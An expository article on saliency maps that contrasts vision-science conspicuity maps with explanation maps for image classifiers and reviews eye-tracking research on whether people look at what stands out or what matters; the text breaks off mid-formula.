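# Whether saliency maps reveal what deep vision models rely on

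## What are the two kinds of saliency map?

A saliency map scores every point of an image by importance. It is usually shown as a heat map laid over the image, with warm colours for high scores. The two kinds of map define importance differently. Vision scientists designed the *conspicuity map* to predict where people look, so a region scores high if it differs from its surroundings, as a red berry differs from green leaves. Machine-learning researchers designed the *explanation map*, also called an attribution map, to inspect programs that recognise objects in photographs. In an explanation map, a pixel should score high if it moved the program towards its answer.

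For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, both maps may show a bright patch over the dog, so people can easily mistake what stands out in the image for what the model used.

### Classifiers, scores and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a digital image and returns one number, the *class score* or logit, for each category on a fixed list. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels comes to about 150,000 input numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Explanation maps often work with the scores, because the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "wolf" has fallen. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used scores for this reason when they generated images typical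 of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

Much of the research on explanation maps concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional network is a stack of layers, and each convolutional layer slides small filters across the output of the layer below, recording how strongly each patch matches each filter. The network learns its filters through training, which adjusts its weights, often millions of them, until its scores for labelled photographs are mostly right. According to van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, early layers are mostly sensitive to edges, blobs and colours, such as the edge of an orange stripe. Later layers combine these into textures, such as an orange and white pattern, and then into parts of objects, such as the fin of an anemone fish. Simonyan and colleagues' network had five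 convolutional layers and three other layers. They trained it on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and it ranked the correct class first for about 60% of the validation images.

It is hard to tell why such a network made a decision. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) attributes this to the long computation and to the small inputs, since a single pixel means little on its own. The simplest way around this is to measure how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Suppose the score for "dog" is 8.00, and raising one pixel value by 0.01 lifts it to 8.02. The slope of the score at that pixel is then 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. The *gradient* is the list of these slopes, one for each input number, and back-propagation computes them all in a single backward pass through the network.

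For a linear classifier, whose score is S(x) = w·x + b, the slopes are simply the weights w, and they are the same for every image. In a deep network they differ from image to image. Near a given image x₀ the score behaves approximately like a linear function,

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w·(x − x₀),

where w is the gradient at x₀. The approximation is good for small changes and may be poor for large ones, such as deleting the dog.

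### What goes into each map

A conspicuity map is a function C(x) of the image x alone, so it doesn't depend on how well a classifier works or whether there is one. An explanation map is a function E(x, f, c) of the image, the classifier f and the class in question c. *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) defines the explanatory kind as heat maps of the areas that played an important role in a model's decision, which requires a model. The notation in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) also includes the model as an argument, while the single input and the training data are optional.

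A made-up case shows why this matters. A camera in a nature reserve photographs an ibex standing in shadow beside a bright red tag on a post. Rangers put such tags where ibex feed, so in the training photographs the tag and the animal nearly always appear together. Two classifiers both give "ibex" a score of 6 on this photograph. One computes its score from the animal alone and the other from the tag alone. Covering up parts of the photograph separates them:

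| Photograph | Score of the animal classifier | Score of the tag classifier |
|---|---|---|
| As taken | 6 | 6 |
| Tag covered | 6 | 0 |
| Animal covered | 0 | 6 |

The conspicuity map of the original photograph peaks on the tag. The map is computed from the image alone, so it is the same for both classifiers, although one relies on the tag and the other on the animal. It therefore cannot correctly show what each classifier relies on. It happens to match the tag classifier, but if the animal had stood in sunlight beside a faded tag, it would have matched the animal classifier, with no change in either program. Any map computed from the image alone has this limitation, even one that predicts human gaze perfectly.

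This argument doesn't rule out that trained networks usually rely on conspicuous regions. If they do, C(x) would be a good guess at what a network relies on, but only experiments on networks can provide evidence that they do. The argument also doesn't show that explanation maps are reliable. E can differ between the two classifiers because it takes f as an input, but a procedure can take a model as input and still produce a map that depends mostly on the image.

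*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) describes a real version of the pair. Researchers trained two networks on the same images of objects in scenes, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. When they removed the object's pixels, the object network fell to random guessing and the scene network lost no accuracy. Filling the background with grey had the reverse effect. Each image has only one conspicuity map, but the two networks depend on different parts of the image.

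The class c also matters because evidence for one class may be evidence against another. Even with all three inputs fixed, users may have different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" The second question involves two classes, so a map for "husky" alone may not answer it. The paper also argues that the field still has no consensus on what explanation maps are for.

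### How one word came to have both senses

The attention sense of "saliency map" came first. In *Selecting one Among the Many*, a memo of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Koch and Ullman (1984) asked how a visual system could pick "interesting" locations before it had recognised anything. They proposed a set of maps, each covering the whole visual field and representing one simple property, such as colour, orientation or movement. Locations that differ from their neighbours stand out in these maps, so a red blob is more conspicuous among green blobs than among red ones. A further map, which they named the saliency map, combines the others into "one global measure of conspicuity". A network then finds the most conspicuous location and passes its properties on for closer analysis. Koch and Ullman allowed that higher brain centres might adjust the weight of each property, but in their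 model conspicuity depended mainly on how much a location differed from its surroundings.

The journal version, *Shifts in selective visual attention* (Koch and Ullman, 1985), added that inhibiting the chosen location makes attention move to the next most conspicuous one. Itti and Koch (2001) credit that paper with the first explicit and neurally plausible computational architecture for controlling visual attention. A version of this architecture that worked on ordinary photographs followed in 1998.

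Neural-network engineers had meanwhile begun to use "saliency" in a sense that involved neither images nor attention. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted to shrink networks by deleting weights that had little effect. They defined a weight's saliency as the change in the training objective caused by deleting that weight. Deleting each weight in turn to measure this would take too long, so they estimated the change as h·u²/2, where u is the weight and h is the second derivative of the objective with respect to it.

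Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, applied this idea to inputs instead of weights. They defined a pixel's saliency as the change in the network's training cost when that pixel is removed, and cited *Optimal Brain Damage* for the word "saliency". Their definition calls for retraining the network after each removal, which was impractical with 34,863 active points in each brain scan, so they used an approximation without retraining. One of their networks estimated how often people's eyes were jumping from point to point, using 64 scans of eight subjects, and its map highlighted the visual cortex. This use of "saliency map", for a picture of what a trained network depends on, came 18 years before the paper by Simonyan and colleagues. The 1995 map summarized the network over its whole training set, whereas the modern kind, E(x, f, c),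 concerns one image and one class. Also in 1995, Niebur and Koch presented a saliency map in the attention sense, in *Control of Selective Visual Attention*, at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Other engineers measured the saliency of an input by derivatives. *Feature Saliency Measures*, a 1990s survey, describes a "derivative-based philosophy" of rating each feature by the relative change it produces in the network's output or probability of error. Simonyan and colleagues applied derivatives to large image classifiers in 2013. Their "image-specific class saliency map" shows the size of the class score's gradient at each pixel of a given image. They credited a similar technique to a 2010 paper by Baehrens and others, but cited neither Koch and Ullman nor Mørch and colleagues. They may still have taken the word "saliency" from earlier work, since it was already common in computer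 vision.

The word was already ambiguous in computer vision by 2011, when Traver, in *What Do You Mean by "Salience"?*, counted four meanings in the literature: standing out to a viewer, being distinctive enough to match across photographs, being likely to contain something relevant to the task, and belonging to a meaningful object. Traver complained that authors criticised one another's methods while using the word differently. The list does not include explaining a classifier's decision. The term now also has a third common use, for the output of networks trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people will fixate, such as the one in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025).

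### Four questions about one region

Much of the confusion between the maps comes from treating four different questions about a region of an image, such as the red tag, as if they were the same.

| Question | What the answer depends on | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the region stand out? | The image | Compare the region with its surroundings |
| Is it task-informative? | The labelled data | Test whether the feature and the correct label go together across many images |
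| Does the model rely on it? | The model and the image | Change the region, hold the rest fixed and see whether the output changes |
| Would a person expect it to matter? | The person | Ask people, or have them outline the region |

The tag stands out, and it is *task-informative* in the reserve's photographs because it correlates with the label "ibex". Only the tag classifier *relies* on it. A zoologist would expect the animal to matter. In photographs from another reserve, where the same tags mark water pumps, the tag would stand out just as much but would no longer help identify an ibex.

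Wilming and colleagues formally define task-informativeness as statistical dependence between a feature X and the label Y, meaning that p(x, y) differs from p(x)·p(y) for some values. This depends only on the data, not on how a model uses the feature. The definition applies to each feature separately, so it misses two pixels that predict the label only in combination.

Wilming and colleagues show with a little algebra that a good model can rely on a feature that carries no information about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*. In a simplified version of their example, a patch on an animal has brightness x₁ = s + r, where s identifies the species and r is the strength of the daylight. A nearby rock has brightness x₂ = r. The rock is useless for telling species apart, since daylight is the same for all of them. Yet the best classifier computes x₁ − x₂ = s, because subtracting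 the rock's brightness cancels the daylight. If s = 3 and r = 2, the score is 5 − 2 = 3. If the rock is then painted so that its brightness rises to 4, the score drops to 1 even though the animal hasn't changed, so the model relies on the rock. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that lighting, weather and objects in front of the target could all be suppressors in photographs.

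Haufe and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from a nearly identical example, that it is unclear what "using a feature" means. If the daylight changes, both patches brighten together and the score stays at 3, so in one sense the model ignores daylight. This is compatible with the earlier result, because painting the rock changes one input while the other stays fixed, whereas a change in daylight changes both. The table uses "reliance" in the first sense, the effect of changing one input alone. That sense suits the question of what a network computes, but a network can rely on a region in this way even if the region has nothing to do with the label.

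In 1995, Mørch and colleagues measured what their networks depended on and took the maps to show which brain regions were related to the task. In their eye-movement study, other methods of analysis pointed to the same regions, which makes this interpretation plausible there, but the map alone could not have established it.

Simonyan and colleagues did not separate what a network relies on from what people expect it to rely on. They ranked pixels by their influence on the score, wrote that the most influential ones can be expected to correspond to the object's location, and entered the maps in a contest for drawing boxes around objects. For 46.4% of the test images, none of their five guesses was right, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on location labels. That was respectable for a network trained without location labels, but it is a result about *localization*, which is how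 well a map matches a region that people have outlined. They noted that the map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object, so they used a colour-based segmentation program to spread the highlighted area over the rest. The spreading improves the box, but it can also add pixels that the network hardly depended on.

A faithful explanation map for the tag classifier would score badly on localization, because it would mark the tag and miss the ibex. Someone who judged maps by how well they covered the animal would prefer a misleading one. The same habit also affects how people judge the model. Haufe and colleagues describe a radiologist who trusts a cancer diagnosis after being told that it is based on the patch of tissue the radiologist would have picked. If the map used to support that claim marks suspicious-looking tissue whatever the model does, the radiologist's trust has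 no basis in how the model reached its diagnosis.

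## How does a bottom-up model decide what stands out?

Vision scientists call the models behind conspicuity maps *bottom-up* because these models ignore what the viewer is looking for. Top-down attention depends on a goal, such as finding a friend in a crowd. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, turned Koch and Ullman's bottom-up scheme into a program that runs on ordinary photographs. Dozens of other models followed, and Borji, Tavakoli and Bylinskii (2019), in *Bottom-up Attention, Models of*, mention an earlier review of theirs that covered 53.

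### Why one odd item is easy to find

The 1998 model implements an idea from psychology. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposed that people register simple features, such as colours and orientations, automatically across the whole visual field at once, but that joining features into an object takes focused attention, which handles one location at a time. If this is right, a target with a unique colour should be as easy to find among thirty items as among five, but a target unique only in its combination of features should take longer to find with every item added.

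Treisman and Gelade tested this on six people with cards showing 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The non-target letters were brown Ts and green Xs. When people looked for a blue letter or an S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds to the search time. When they looked for a green T, which shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the Ts, search time rose in a straight line, as if they were checking the letters one by one at about 60 milliseconds each. The rise was 0.43 times as steep when the green T was present as when it was absent. This is close to the ratio of one half expected if people stop when they find the target, which would happen on average midway through the card.

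### From a photograph to 42 feature maps

The model's basic operation compares a small spot with the wider area around it. The simplest filter of this kind is the *difference of Gaussians*. Itti and Koch, in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, define it as a narrow bell curve minus a broader one with the same centre, and give it as a way to imitate neurons that detect brightness contrast. In practice, one blurs the image slightly, blurs a copy heavily and subtracts the second from the first:

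D = G₁ ∗ I − G₂ ∗ I,

where I is the brightness of the image, G₁ is the narrow curve, G₂ is the broad one and ∗ stands for blurring.

The filter marks the whole of a small spot but only the border of a large one. A row of pixels shows this, using plain averages instead of bell curves. Suppose the filter takes each pixel's brightness and subtracts the average of the five pixels centred on it. If every pixel has brightness 10 except for one with 20, the result is 20 − 12 = 8 at the bright pixel and 10 − 10 = 0 far away. If the row instead changes from 10 to 20 and stays there, the result is 4 at the first bright pixel and 0 from the third onwards.

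Itti and colleagues ran this comparison at several sizes. Their program starts from a colour image, usually 640 by 480 pixels, then blurs it and halves its width and height eight times. This gives nine scales, numbered 0 to 8. The image is 160 by 120 pixels at scale 2, 40 by 30 at scale 4, and only two or three pixels wide at scale 8.

The centre is a pixel at scale c, where c is 2, 3 or 4. The surround is the corresponding pixel at scale s, which is three or four steps coarser. This gives six pairs of scales: 2–5, 2–6, 3–6, 3–7, 4–7 and 4–8. For each pair, the program enlarges the coarse picture to the size of the fine one and subtracts them pixel by pixel, an operation written ⊖. It does this for three kinds of feature.

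**Intensity.** The intensity of a pixel is the average of its red, green and blue values, I = (r + g + b)/3. Each of the six pairs gives one feature map, |I(c) ⊖ I(s)|. Because of the absolute value, a dark spot on a bright background counts as much as a bright spot on a dark one.

**Colour.** The program first divides r, g and b by the intensity, so that a change of shade doesn't pass for a change of colour. It treats pixels darker than a tenth of the image's maximum as colourless. It then computes how red, green, blue or yellow each pixel is. Redness, for example, is R = r − (g + b)/2, with negative values set to zero. One set of six maps compares red with green and another compares blue with yellow, which gives 12 maps. The red–green map is

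|(R(c) − G(c)) ⊖ (R(s) − G(s))|,

so it is high for a red tag on green grass. The formula printed in 1998 has G(s) − R(s) in the second bracket. Taken literally, it would give zero for a red spot on an equally green ground and a high value for an evenly red wall. This is the opposite of what the surrounding text describes, so it is presumably a slip.

**Orientation.** The program uses Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges at a particular angle, to measure how strongly each part of the picture is oriented at 0°, 45°, 90° or 135°. It then compares centre and surround for each angle. Four angles and six centre-surround pairs give 24 maps, which brings the total to 42.

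### How the maps become one

Simply adding 42 maps would work badly. A red tag may show up in only a few of them, and clutter that produces moderate values in all the others could drown it out. Itti and colleagues therefore weight each map by how far its highest peak exceeds its other peaks. Their rule has three steps:

1. Rescale the map so that its values run from 0 to a fixed maximum M.
2. Find the highest peak, which now has the value M, and compute the average m of all the other local peaks.
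3. Multiply the whole map by (M − m)².

If M is 10, a map with one strong peak and others that average 2 has a factor of (10 − 2)² = 64. A map whose other peaks average 9 has a factor of (10 − 9)² = 1. The third step therefore raises the first map's highest value from 10 to 640 and leaves the second map's at 10. A single red tag on a green hillside produces the first kind of map, and a field of poppies produces the second.

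Under the rule, a region's score depends on the whole image, so adding more tags elsewhere lowers the first tag's score. The rule can also suppress too much. If a map contains exactly two peaks and both reach 10, the factor is zero and both disappear.

After weighting, the program shrinks the maps to scale 4 and adds them up by type. This produces three *channel maps*, one each for intensity, colour and orientation. For orientation, it first makes a separate map for each of the four angles and weights those again. Itti and colleagues call the three results "conspicuity maps", but each covers only one type of feature. The conspicuity map proper is the average of the three, after another round of the same weighting:

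C = [N(intensity) + N(colour) + N(orientation)] / 3,

where N stands for the three-step rule. Similar features therefore compete with one another, while colour, intensity and orientation contribute separately.

A simulated *winner-take-all* network of neurons then selects locations from the map. Each point charges up at a rate set by its conspicuity, and the first to reach a threshold suppresses all the others. Attention moves to a disk around that point, with a radius of one-sixth of the image's shorter side. The network then resets and blocks the chosen area for about 500 to 900 milliseconds of simulated time, so that the next most conspicuous location can win. This is called *inhibition of return*. In one street photograph, an orange telephone box was selected first, mainly because of its strong peak in the colour channel map.

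### What the 1998 tests found

Itti and colleagues first gave the model artificial displays like those in the search experiments. When the target differed from the distractors in colour, intensity, orientation or size alone, the model always attended to it first, however many distractors there were. When the target was the only red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones, its search time grew linearly with the number of distractors.

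Both results follow from the weighting rule. A unique colour produces one high peak in a colour map, so the rule multiplies that map by a large factor. When the target is a red horizontal bar among mixed bars, every relevant map contains many similar peaks, because many other bars are red and many others are horizontal. The model must then go through the bars one at a time until it reaches the target. The tests confirm that the model behaves as feature integration theory predicts people will, but they are weak evidence for the theory itself, since Itti and colleagues based the model on it.

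Success on artificial displays also carries over poorly to photographs. *Do Saliency Models Detect Odd-One-Out Targets?* (2020) examined photographs in which one object differs from a group of similar ones. The three best classical models distinguished the target in 55% of cases, and the three best deep-learning models in 45%. The classical models made the target stand out strongly in only 10% of the images, and the deep ones in 15%. Every model did better when the target had an odd colour than when it differed in some other way.

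In another 1998 experiment, Itti and colleagues tested whether conspicuity is the same as fine detail. They used 258 outdoor and indoor scenes: 90 with traffic signs, 104 with a red soda can and 64 with a vehicle's emergency triangle. They measured the *spatial frequency content* of small patches, roughly the number of different wave patterns needed to describe a patch. Gravel needs many more than a blank wall.

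The model favoured detailed places. The first location it chose had 2.5 times the average content of its image, and the eighth had 1.6 times. But these were often not the most detailed places, as the first had 0.90 of the image's maximum content and the eighth only 0.55. Detail and conspicuity differed most in images with large areas of speckle or strongly varying light. Such areas are full of detail, but the weighting rule gives them low conspicuity because no part of them differs much from the rest.

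This shows that the model measures something other than detail. Itti and colleagues also judged that it came closer to human saliency, but they based this on their own impression of what stood out. They acknowledged that photographs offered no objective reference and that observers may disagree. Testing how well such models predict where people look requires eye-tracking data.

A target can pop out in the model only if one of the 42 feature maps represents the property that makes it different. The 1998 version has no map for movement, T-junctions or whether a contour is closed, so targets that differ only in these ways don't pop out.

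### Where labels could have entered

Only the pixel values vary from one photograph to the next. Itti and colleagues fixed everything else in advance, including the scales, the angles, the equal weights of the three channels and the size of the attended disk. The program uses no category names, task or classifier.

A later variant does use labels of a kind. In *Feature combination strategies for saliency-based visual attention systems*, Itti and Koch compared four ways of combining feature maps on three sets of colour photographs. Plain summation always did worst. Weights learned for a given kind of target did best and cut the time needed to find it by a factor of three to eight, but the resulting systems generalised poorly, and their maps reflect what the trainers wanted to find.

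Task information can also enter through a second map. In *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience and Its Applications*, Itti separates salience from relevance and describes a "task relevance map" for places that matter to a person's task. Itti writes that filling in this map properly would amount to solving most of the problems of vision. A conspicuity map avoids this difficulty because it requires no understanding of the scene.

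### Other definitions of standing out

"Different from its surroundings" can mean many things, and later researchers replaced parts of the 1998 model. Harel, Koch and Perona, in *Graph-Based Visual Saliency*, divide bottom-up models into three stages: extracting features, finding unusual values in each feature map, and concentrating the result on a few locations before combining the maps. The models differ mostly in the second and third stages. According to Borji and colleagues, the 1998 model was meant to find conspicuous regions regardless of where people look, while later models increasingly aimed to predict eye movements.

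**Rarity.** Bruce and Tsotsos, in *Saliency Based on Information Maximization*, equate standing out with being improbable. They score a patch x by its *self-information*,

C(x) = −log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of finding such a patch in the same image. If 1 patch in 100 is red and the others are green, the red one scores −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6 and each green one about 0.01. If half the patches are red, a red patch scores only 0.7.

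Estimating p(x) is difficult because a patch of 7 by 7 pixels with three colour values each has 147 numbers, and a single image has too few patches to show how often each combination occurs. Bruce and Tsotsos therefore describe each patch as a mixture of basic patterns that are as independent of one another as possible. They estimate how common each pattern's strength is within the image, then multiply these probabilities to estimate p(x). They learned the patterns from 360,000 patches of 3,600 natural photographs, so the model does use training data, but no labels.

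Rarity differs from detail even more than the 1998 measure does. In one of Bruce and Tsotsos's photographs, candles of many colours and orientations surround an empty area, which gets the highest score because nothing else in the picture resembles it. Similarly, a vertical line stands out among horizontal lines but not among lines at random angles, although the second display is more varied.

**Dissimilarity on a graph.** Harel and colleagues link every location in a feature map to every other. The link between locations i and j has the weight

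w(i, j) = |log(M(i)/M(j))| · exp(−d²/2σ²),

where M(i) is the feature value at i, d is the distance between the two locations and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. An imaginary walker moves from location to location and takes each link with a probability proportional to its weight. A location scores high if the walker spends much of its time there.

Suppose four locations have the values 1, 1, 1 and 4, ignoring distance. Links between equal values have zero weight, so the walker always moves from any of the first three locations to the fourth, then returns to one of the three at random. It spends half its time at the fourth location and a sixth at each of the others. The result is the same for 4, 4, 4 and 1, since the formula treats an unusually low value like an unusually high one. A second walk then concentrates the map by favouring locations that already have high scores.

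As a side effect, the method gives higher scores to locations near the middle of the picture. These are closer on average to all the others, so the walker visits them more often. Part of the score therefore reflects position, even when the middle contains nothing special.

**The spectral residual.** Hou and Zhang's method of 2007 starts from the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has an amplitude A, which is its strength, and a phase P, which fixes where its crests fall. Hou and Zhang reasoned that an image's uniform background shows up as the smooth part of the logarithm of A. Subtracting a local average of log A should leave a residual that belongs to the unusual parts:

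R = log A − h ∗ log A,

C = g ∗ |F⁻¹[exp(R + iP)]|²,

where h and g are blurring filters and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The authors' web page, *Spectral Residual*, gives the core of the method in five lines of code. The program needs no training, but it first reduces the picture to 64 by 64 pixels and discards all colour.

Li, Levine and colleagues (2016) cast doubt on the explanation in *Visual Saliency Based on Scale-Space Analysis in the Frequency Domain*. They replaced the residual R with random noise that had the same average and maximum, and obtained nearly the same map. The map therefore depended mostly on the phase and little on the residual. In photographs, slow waves are normally much stronger than fast ones. Both the residual and the noise make all amplitudes roughly equal, which strengthens the fast waves and therefore the edges and texture.

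Li and colleagues then applied a Laplace filter, which subtracts the values of a pixel's four neighbours from four times the pixel's value, and squared and blurred the result. On their examples, this did about as well as the spectral residual. The same edge filter has since served as a baseline for explanation maps. Li and colleagues conclude that the spectral residual works for small objects on plain backgrounds but has trouble with large objects and cluttered scenes.

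A made-up photograph brings out the differences. A gravel slope fills most of the frame. Near the left edge hangs a small red tag that is exactly as bright as the average of the gravel, and a plain white tarpaulin covers a quarter of the picture. The formulas imply roughly the following:

| Definition | Red tag | White tarpaulin | Gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of Gaussians on brightness | Missed, since only its colour differs | Border only | Individual light and dark stones |
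| 1998 model | Strong peak in the colour maps | Mostly the border | Weak, since its many peaks are alike |
| Self-information | High, since red is rare here | Border high, inside low | Low, since such patches are common |
| Graph-based | High if a feature map includes colour, but less than at the centre | Strongest near the border | Weak to moderate |
| Spectral residual | Missed, since the method discards colour | Border only | Marked as texture |

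## Do people look at what stands out or at what matters for the task?

*Salient Object Detection* (Borji, Cheng and colleagues, 2014) reports that studies that followed the 1998 model used *fixations*, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot between jumps, to test whether people look at what stands out. If a map that ignores the viewer's goals still highlights the places that matter to people, then standing out must be a good sign that a place matters, at least in the kind of picture tested.

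### Scoring a map against gaze

Maps are often scored by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. Each fixated spot, where somebody looked, is paired with each comparison spot, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the map gives the fixated spot the higher value. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect map scores 100%. If the map has the values 9 and 6 at two fixated spots and 7 and 2 at two comparison spots, the fixated spot has the higher value in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 75%.

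The choice of comparison spots matters because of *centre bias*. People tend to look at the middle of a picture whatever it shows, and photographers tend to put their subject there. When eight people looked at 93 photographs by Stephen Shore, where the others had looked in the same picture predicted each person's fixations with an average AUC of 88.9%. Where the others had looked in a different, randomly chosen picture still predicted them with an AUC of 75.7%. A map can therefore score well without containing any information about the picture. Graph-based saliency, whose design favours the middle, has an unfair advantage in a test that ignores centre bias. A stricter test takes its comparison spots from fixations on other pictures, which share the same bias.

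### The case for conspicuity

Conspicuity maps predict gaze better than chance. *The Changing Landscape* (Williams and Castelhano, 2019) reports that people rarely look at large uniform areas, such as a blue sky or a blank wall, and that contrast models give these areas low scores. An item with a unique colour draws attention almost at once, as in the search experiments behind the 1998 model. The review *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* estimates that such visual factors affect attention about as much as instructions do.

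Contrast could predict gaze better than chance even if it didn't attract the eye. Objects usually differ from their background, so people who looked only for objects would also look at high-contrast places.

### What a task changes

In a book published in English in 1967, the psychologist Alfred Yarbus showed that a viewer's eyes followed different paths over the same painting depending on the question the viewer was asked, such as how old the people in it were. The painting's conspicuity map is the same for every question, so it cannot match all of these paths. In 2001 Land and Hayhoe compared recordings of people making tea and making sandwiches. Nearly all eye movements went to objects needed for the task, and people usually looked at the next object before they began to handle it.

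The result is similar when people search for objects. In *Quantifying task-related gaze*, Walter, Freeman and Bex (2024) had people look for objects in 100 scenes. Image salience predicted gaze less well with each successive fixation, while a measure based on the objects' meanings kept its predictive value.

Those who think people look at what stands out can reply that a task merely overrides this bottom-up signal, which should still guide gaze when people have no particular task. Much of the later research therefore studies such *free viewing*.

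### Objects or contrast?

In *Objects predict fixations better than early saliency*, Einhäuser, Spain and Perona (2008) had people judge the Shore photographs as art, describe their content or search them, then name objects they had seen. A map of the named objects, weighted by how many people named each one, predicted fixations better than a conspicuity map in every task. They concluded that contrast affects attention only indirectly, through the objects that people recognise.

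Borji, Sihite and Itti (2013), in *Objects do not predict fixations better than early saliency*, reanalysed the data and found that newer contrast models predicted fixations better than the object map. But that map gave every part of an object the same score, and Nuthmann and Henderson (2010), in *Object-based attentional selection in scene viewing*, had found that fixations cluster near the middle of an object, whereas contrast is often highest at its edge.

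In *Overt attention in natural scenes*, Stoll, Thrun and colleagues (2015) therefore gave each object a bell-shaped peak at its centre. They showed 72 of the photographs to 24 new viewers and took their comparison spots from other pictures. The new object map had an AUC of 67.2%, not significantly different from that of the best contrast model from the reanalysis. Adding that model to the object map raised the AUC only to 69.4%.

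To separate the two explanations, Stoll and colleagues removed the colour and halved the contrast in the half of each picture where the object map was highest. The objects stayed visible, but the contrast model's values were now higher in the rest of the picture. When viewers had to name objects afterwards, the object map scored 63.0% and the contrast model 56.6%. When viewers were free to look anywhere, the scores were 63.1% and 58.1%.

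This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlations because the experimenters moved the contrast themselves. But the study was small, with eight viewers in each group, and in free viewing the object map's lead was reliable only for the second and third fixations. Contrast also still played a role. In the unaltered photographs, viewers were more likely to look at objects with a high peak of conspicuity than at other objects, even after allowing for the objects' size and distance from the centre.

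### Mapping meaning

Object maps treat a coffee cup and a face alike. *Meaning maps*, which Henderson, Hayes and colleagues (2019) review in *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes*, are meant to show how informative each region is. The researchers cut photographs into overlapping circular patches, showed online raters each patch on its own, and asked how informative or recognisable it was. They then averaged the ratings into a smooth map.

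In the first experiment, 65 people studied 40 scenes for 12 seconds each. Meaning and graph-based saliency were strongly correlated, at 0.80 on average. Meaning accounted for 53% of the variance in where people looked, and saliency for 38%. Because the two overlapped so much, the variance each explained beyond the other is more informative. Meaning explained a further 19% after controlling for saliency, while saliency explained only a further 4% after controlling for meaning. Meaning's advantage was present from the first fixation.

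Later experiments found the same pattern when people described a scene aloud, and even when they counted its bright patches, where meaning doesn't help. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the effects of salience are "disguised meaning effects". Centre bias could also explain the pattern, since people tend to look at the middle of a scene and meaningful things tend to be there. *Center Bias Does Not Account for the Advantage of Meaning Over Salience* compares the map of each of 20 scenes with fixations on that scene and on the others, and rejects this explanation.

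Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues objected in 2021 that meaning maps do not measure meaning. They found that meaning maps predicted gaze no better than DeepGaze II, a neural network trained on eye-tracking data, and that neither method accounted for how people look at objects that don't belong in a scene, such as an octopus in a farmyard. The researchers inferred that the raters' scores reflect visual features that merely accompany meaning.

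In *Meaning maps capture the density of local semantic features in scenes*, Henderson, Hayes and colleagues (2021) reply that two methods can miss the same effect for different reasons. They had deliberately left out context by showing raters isolated patches. They also point out that raters produce different maps from the same patches when asked a different question, such as whether a person could grasp the object shown, which would not happen if they were rating contrast.

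The reply answers the inference, but the original maps still measure how recognisable a fragment is, which can differ from its importance in the scene. *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements*, a later paper from the critics' group, reports that adding context to the ratings did not solve the problem of odd objects either. None of this supports returning to simple contrast as the explanation for where people look, because DeepGaze II, the model that did as well as meaning maps, uses features learned for recognising objects.

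### Changing the meaning and keeping the contrast

In *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025) measured a region's importance to the whole scene by deleting one object at a time and checking how much people's descriptions of the picture changed. This resembles testing what a classifier relies on by deleting part of an image and measuring the change in the class score.

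Researchers made 18 pairs of photographs in which a small change altered what was happening but barely affected the saliency map. Both pictures in one pair contained a projector and some clothes, but the projector was crucial to understanding the first picture and the clothes to understanding the second. One group of 50 people looked at the pictures freely, while three other groups of 50 described the scenes, counted objects or searched for an object. The free viewers' fixation maps correlated at 0.54 with the describers' maps, 0.42 with the counters' and 0.32 with the searchers'. People with no instructions seem to look around mainly to work out what is happening.

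Free viewers looked at the same objects more often when the objects were crucial than when they were irrelevant. They also looked at crucial objects more often than at what graph-based saliency, DeepGaze II or meaning maps ranked highest. Those three methods made similar predictions for both pictures in a pair, but where people looked differed between the two.

A second experiment tested whether looking at the crucial object helps people describe a scene. People kept their eyes on either the crucial object or the irrelevant one for half a second, then described the scene. Those who looked at the crucial object gave more accurate descriptions.

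The main analysis excluded fixations on people in the pictures, who attract much of the gaze. The preference for crucial objects became reliable only after the third fixation. Across all fixations on objects, the importance map predicted gaze better than graph-based saliency but only about as well as DeepGaze II and meaning maps. Its advantage is in identifying the object that people look at most.

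### Networks that predict gaze

Networks trained on eye-tracking data, such as DeepGaze II, produce a third kind of map. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge's *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* defines this kind of saliency model, without mentioning contrast, as one that gives the probability of a fixation at each pixel of an image.

Eye-tracking data are scarce, so these predictors usually reuse a network already trained to recognise objects. A filter that responds to faces, for example, helps both to identify what is in a photograph and to predict where people will look. The responses of one filter across the picture form an *activation map*. DeepGaze II leaves the reused network unchanged, trains a small additional part, the readout, to combine its activation maps, and adds a correction for centre bias.

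He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models*, built a simple predictor that makes the principle clear. Its readout is in essence a weighted sum of the 512 activation maps in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an object-recognition network:

G(x) = w₁A₁(x) + w₂A₂(x) + … + w₅₁₂A₅₁₂(x),

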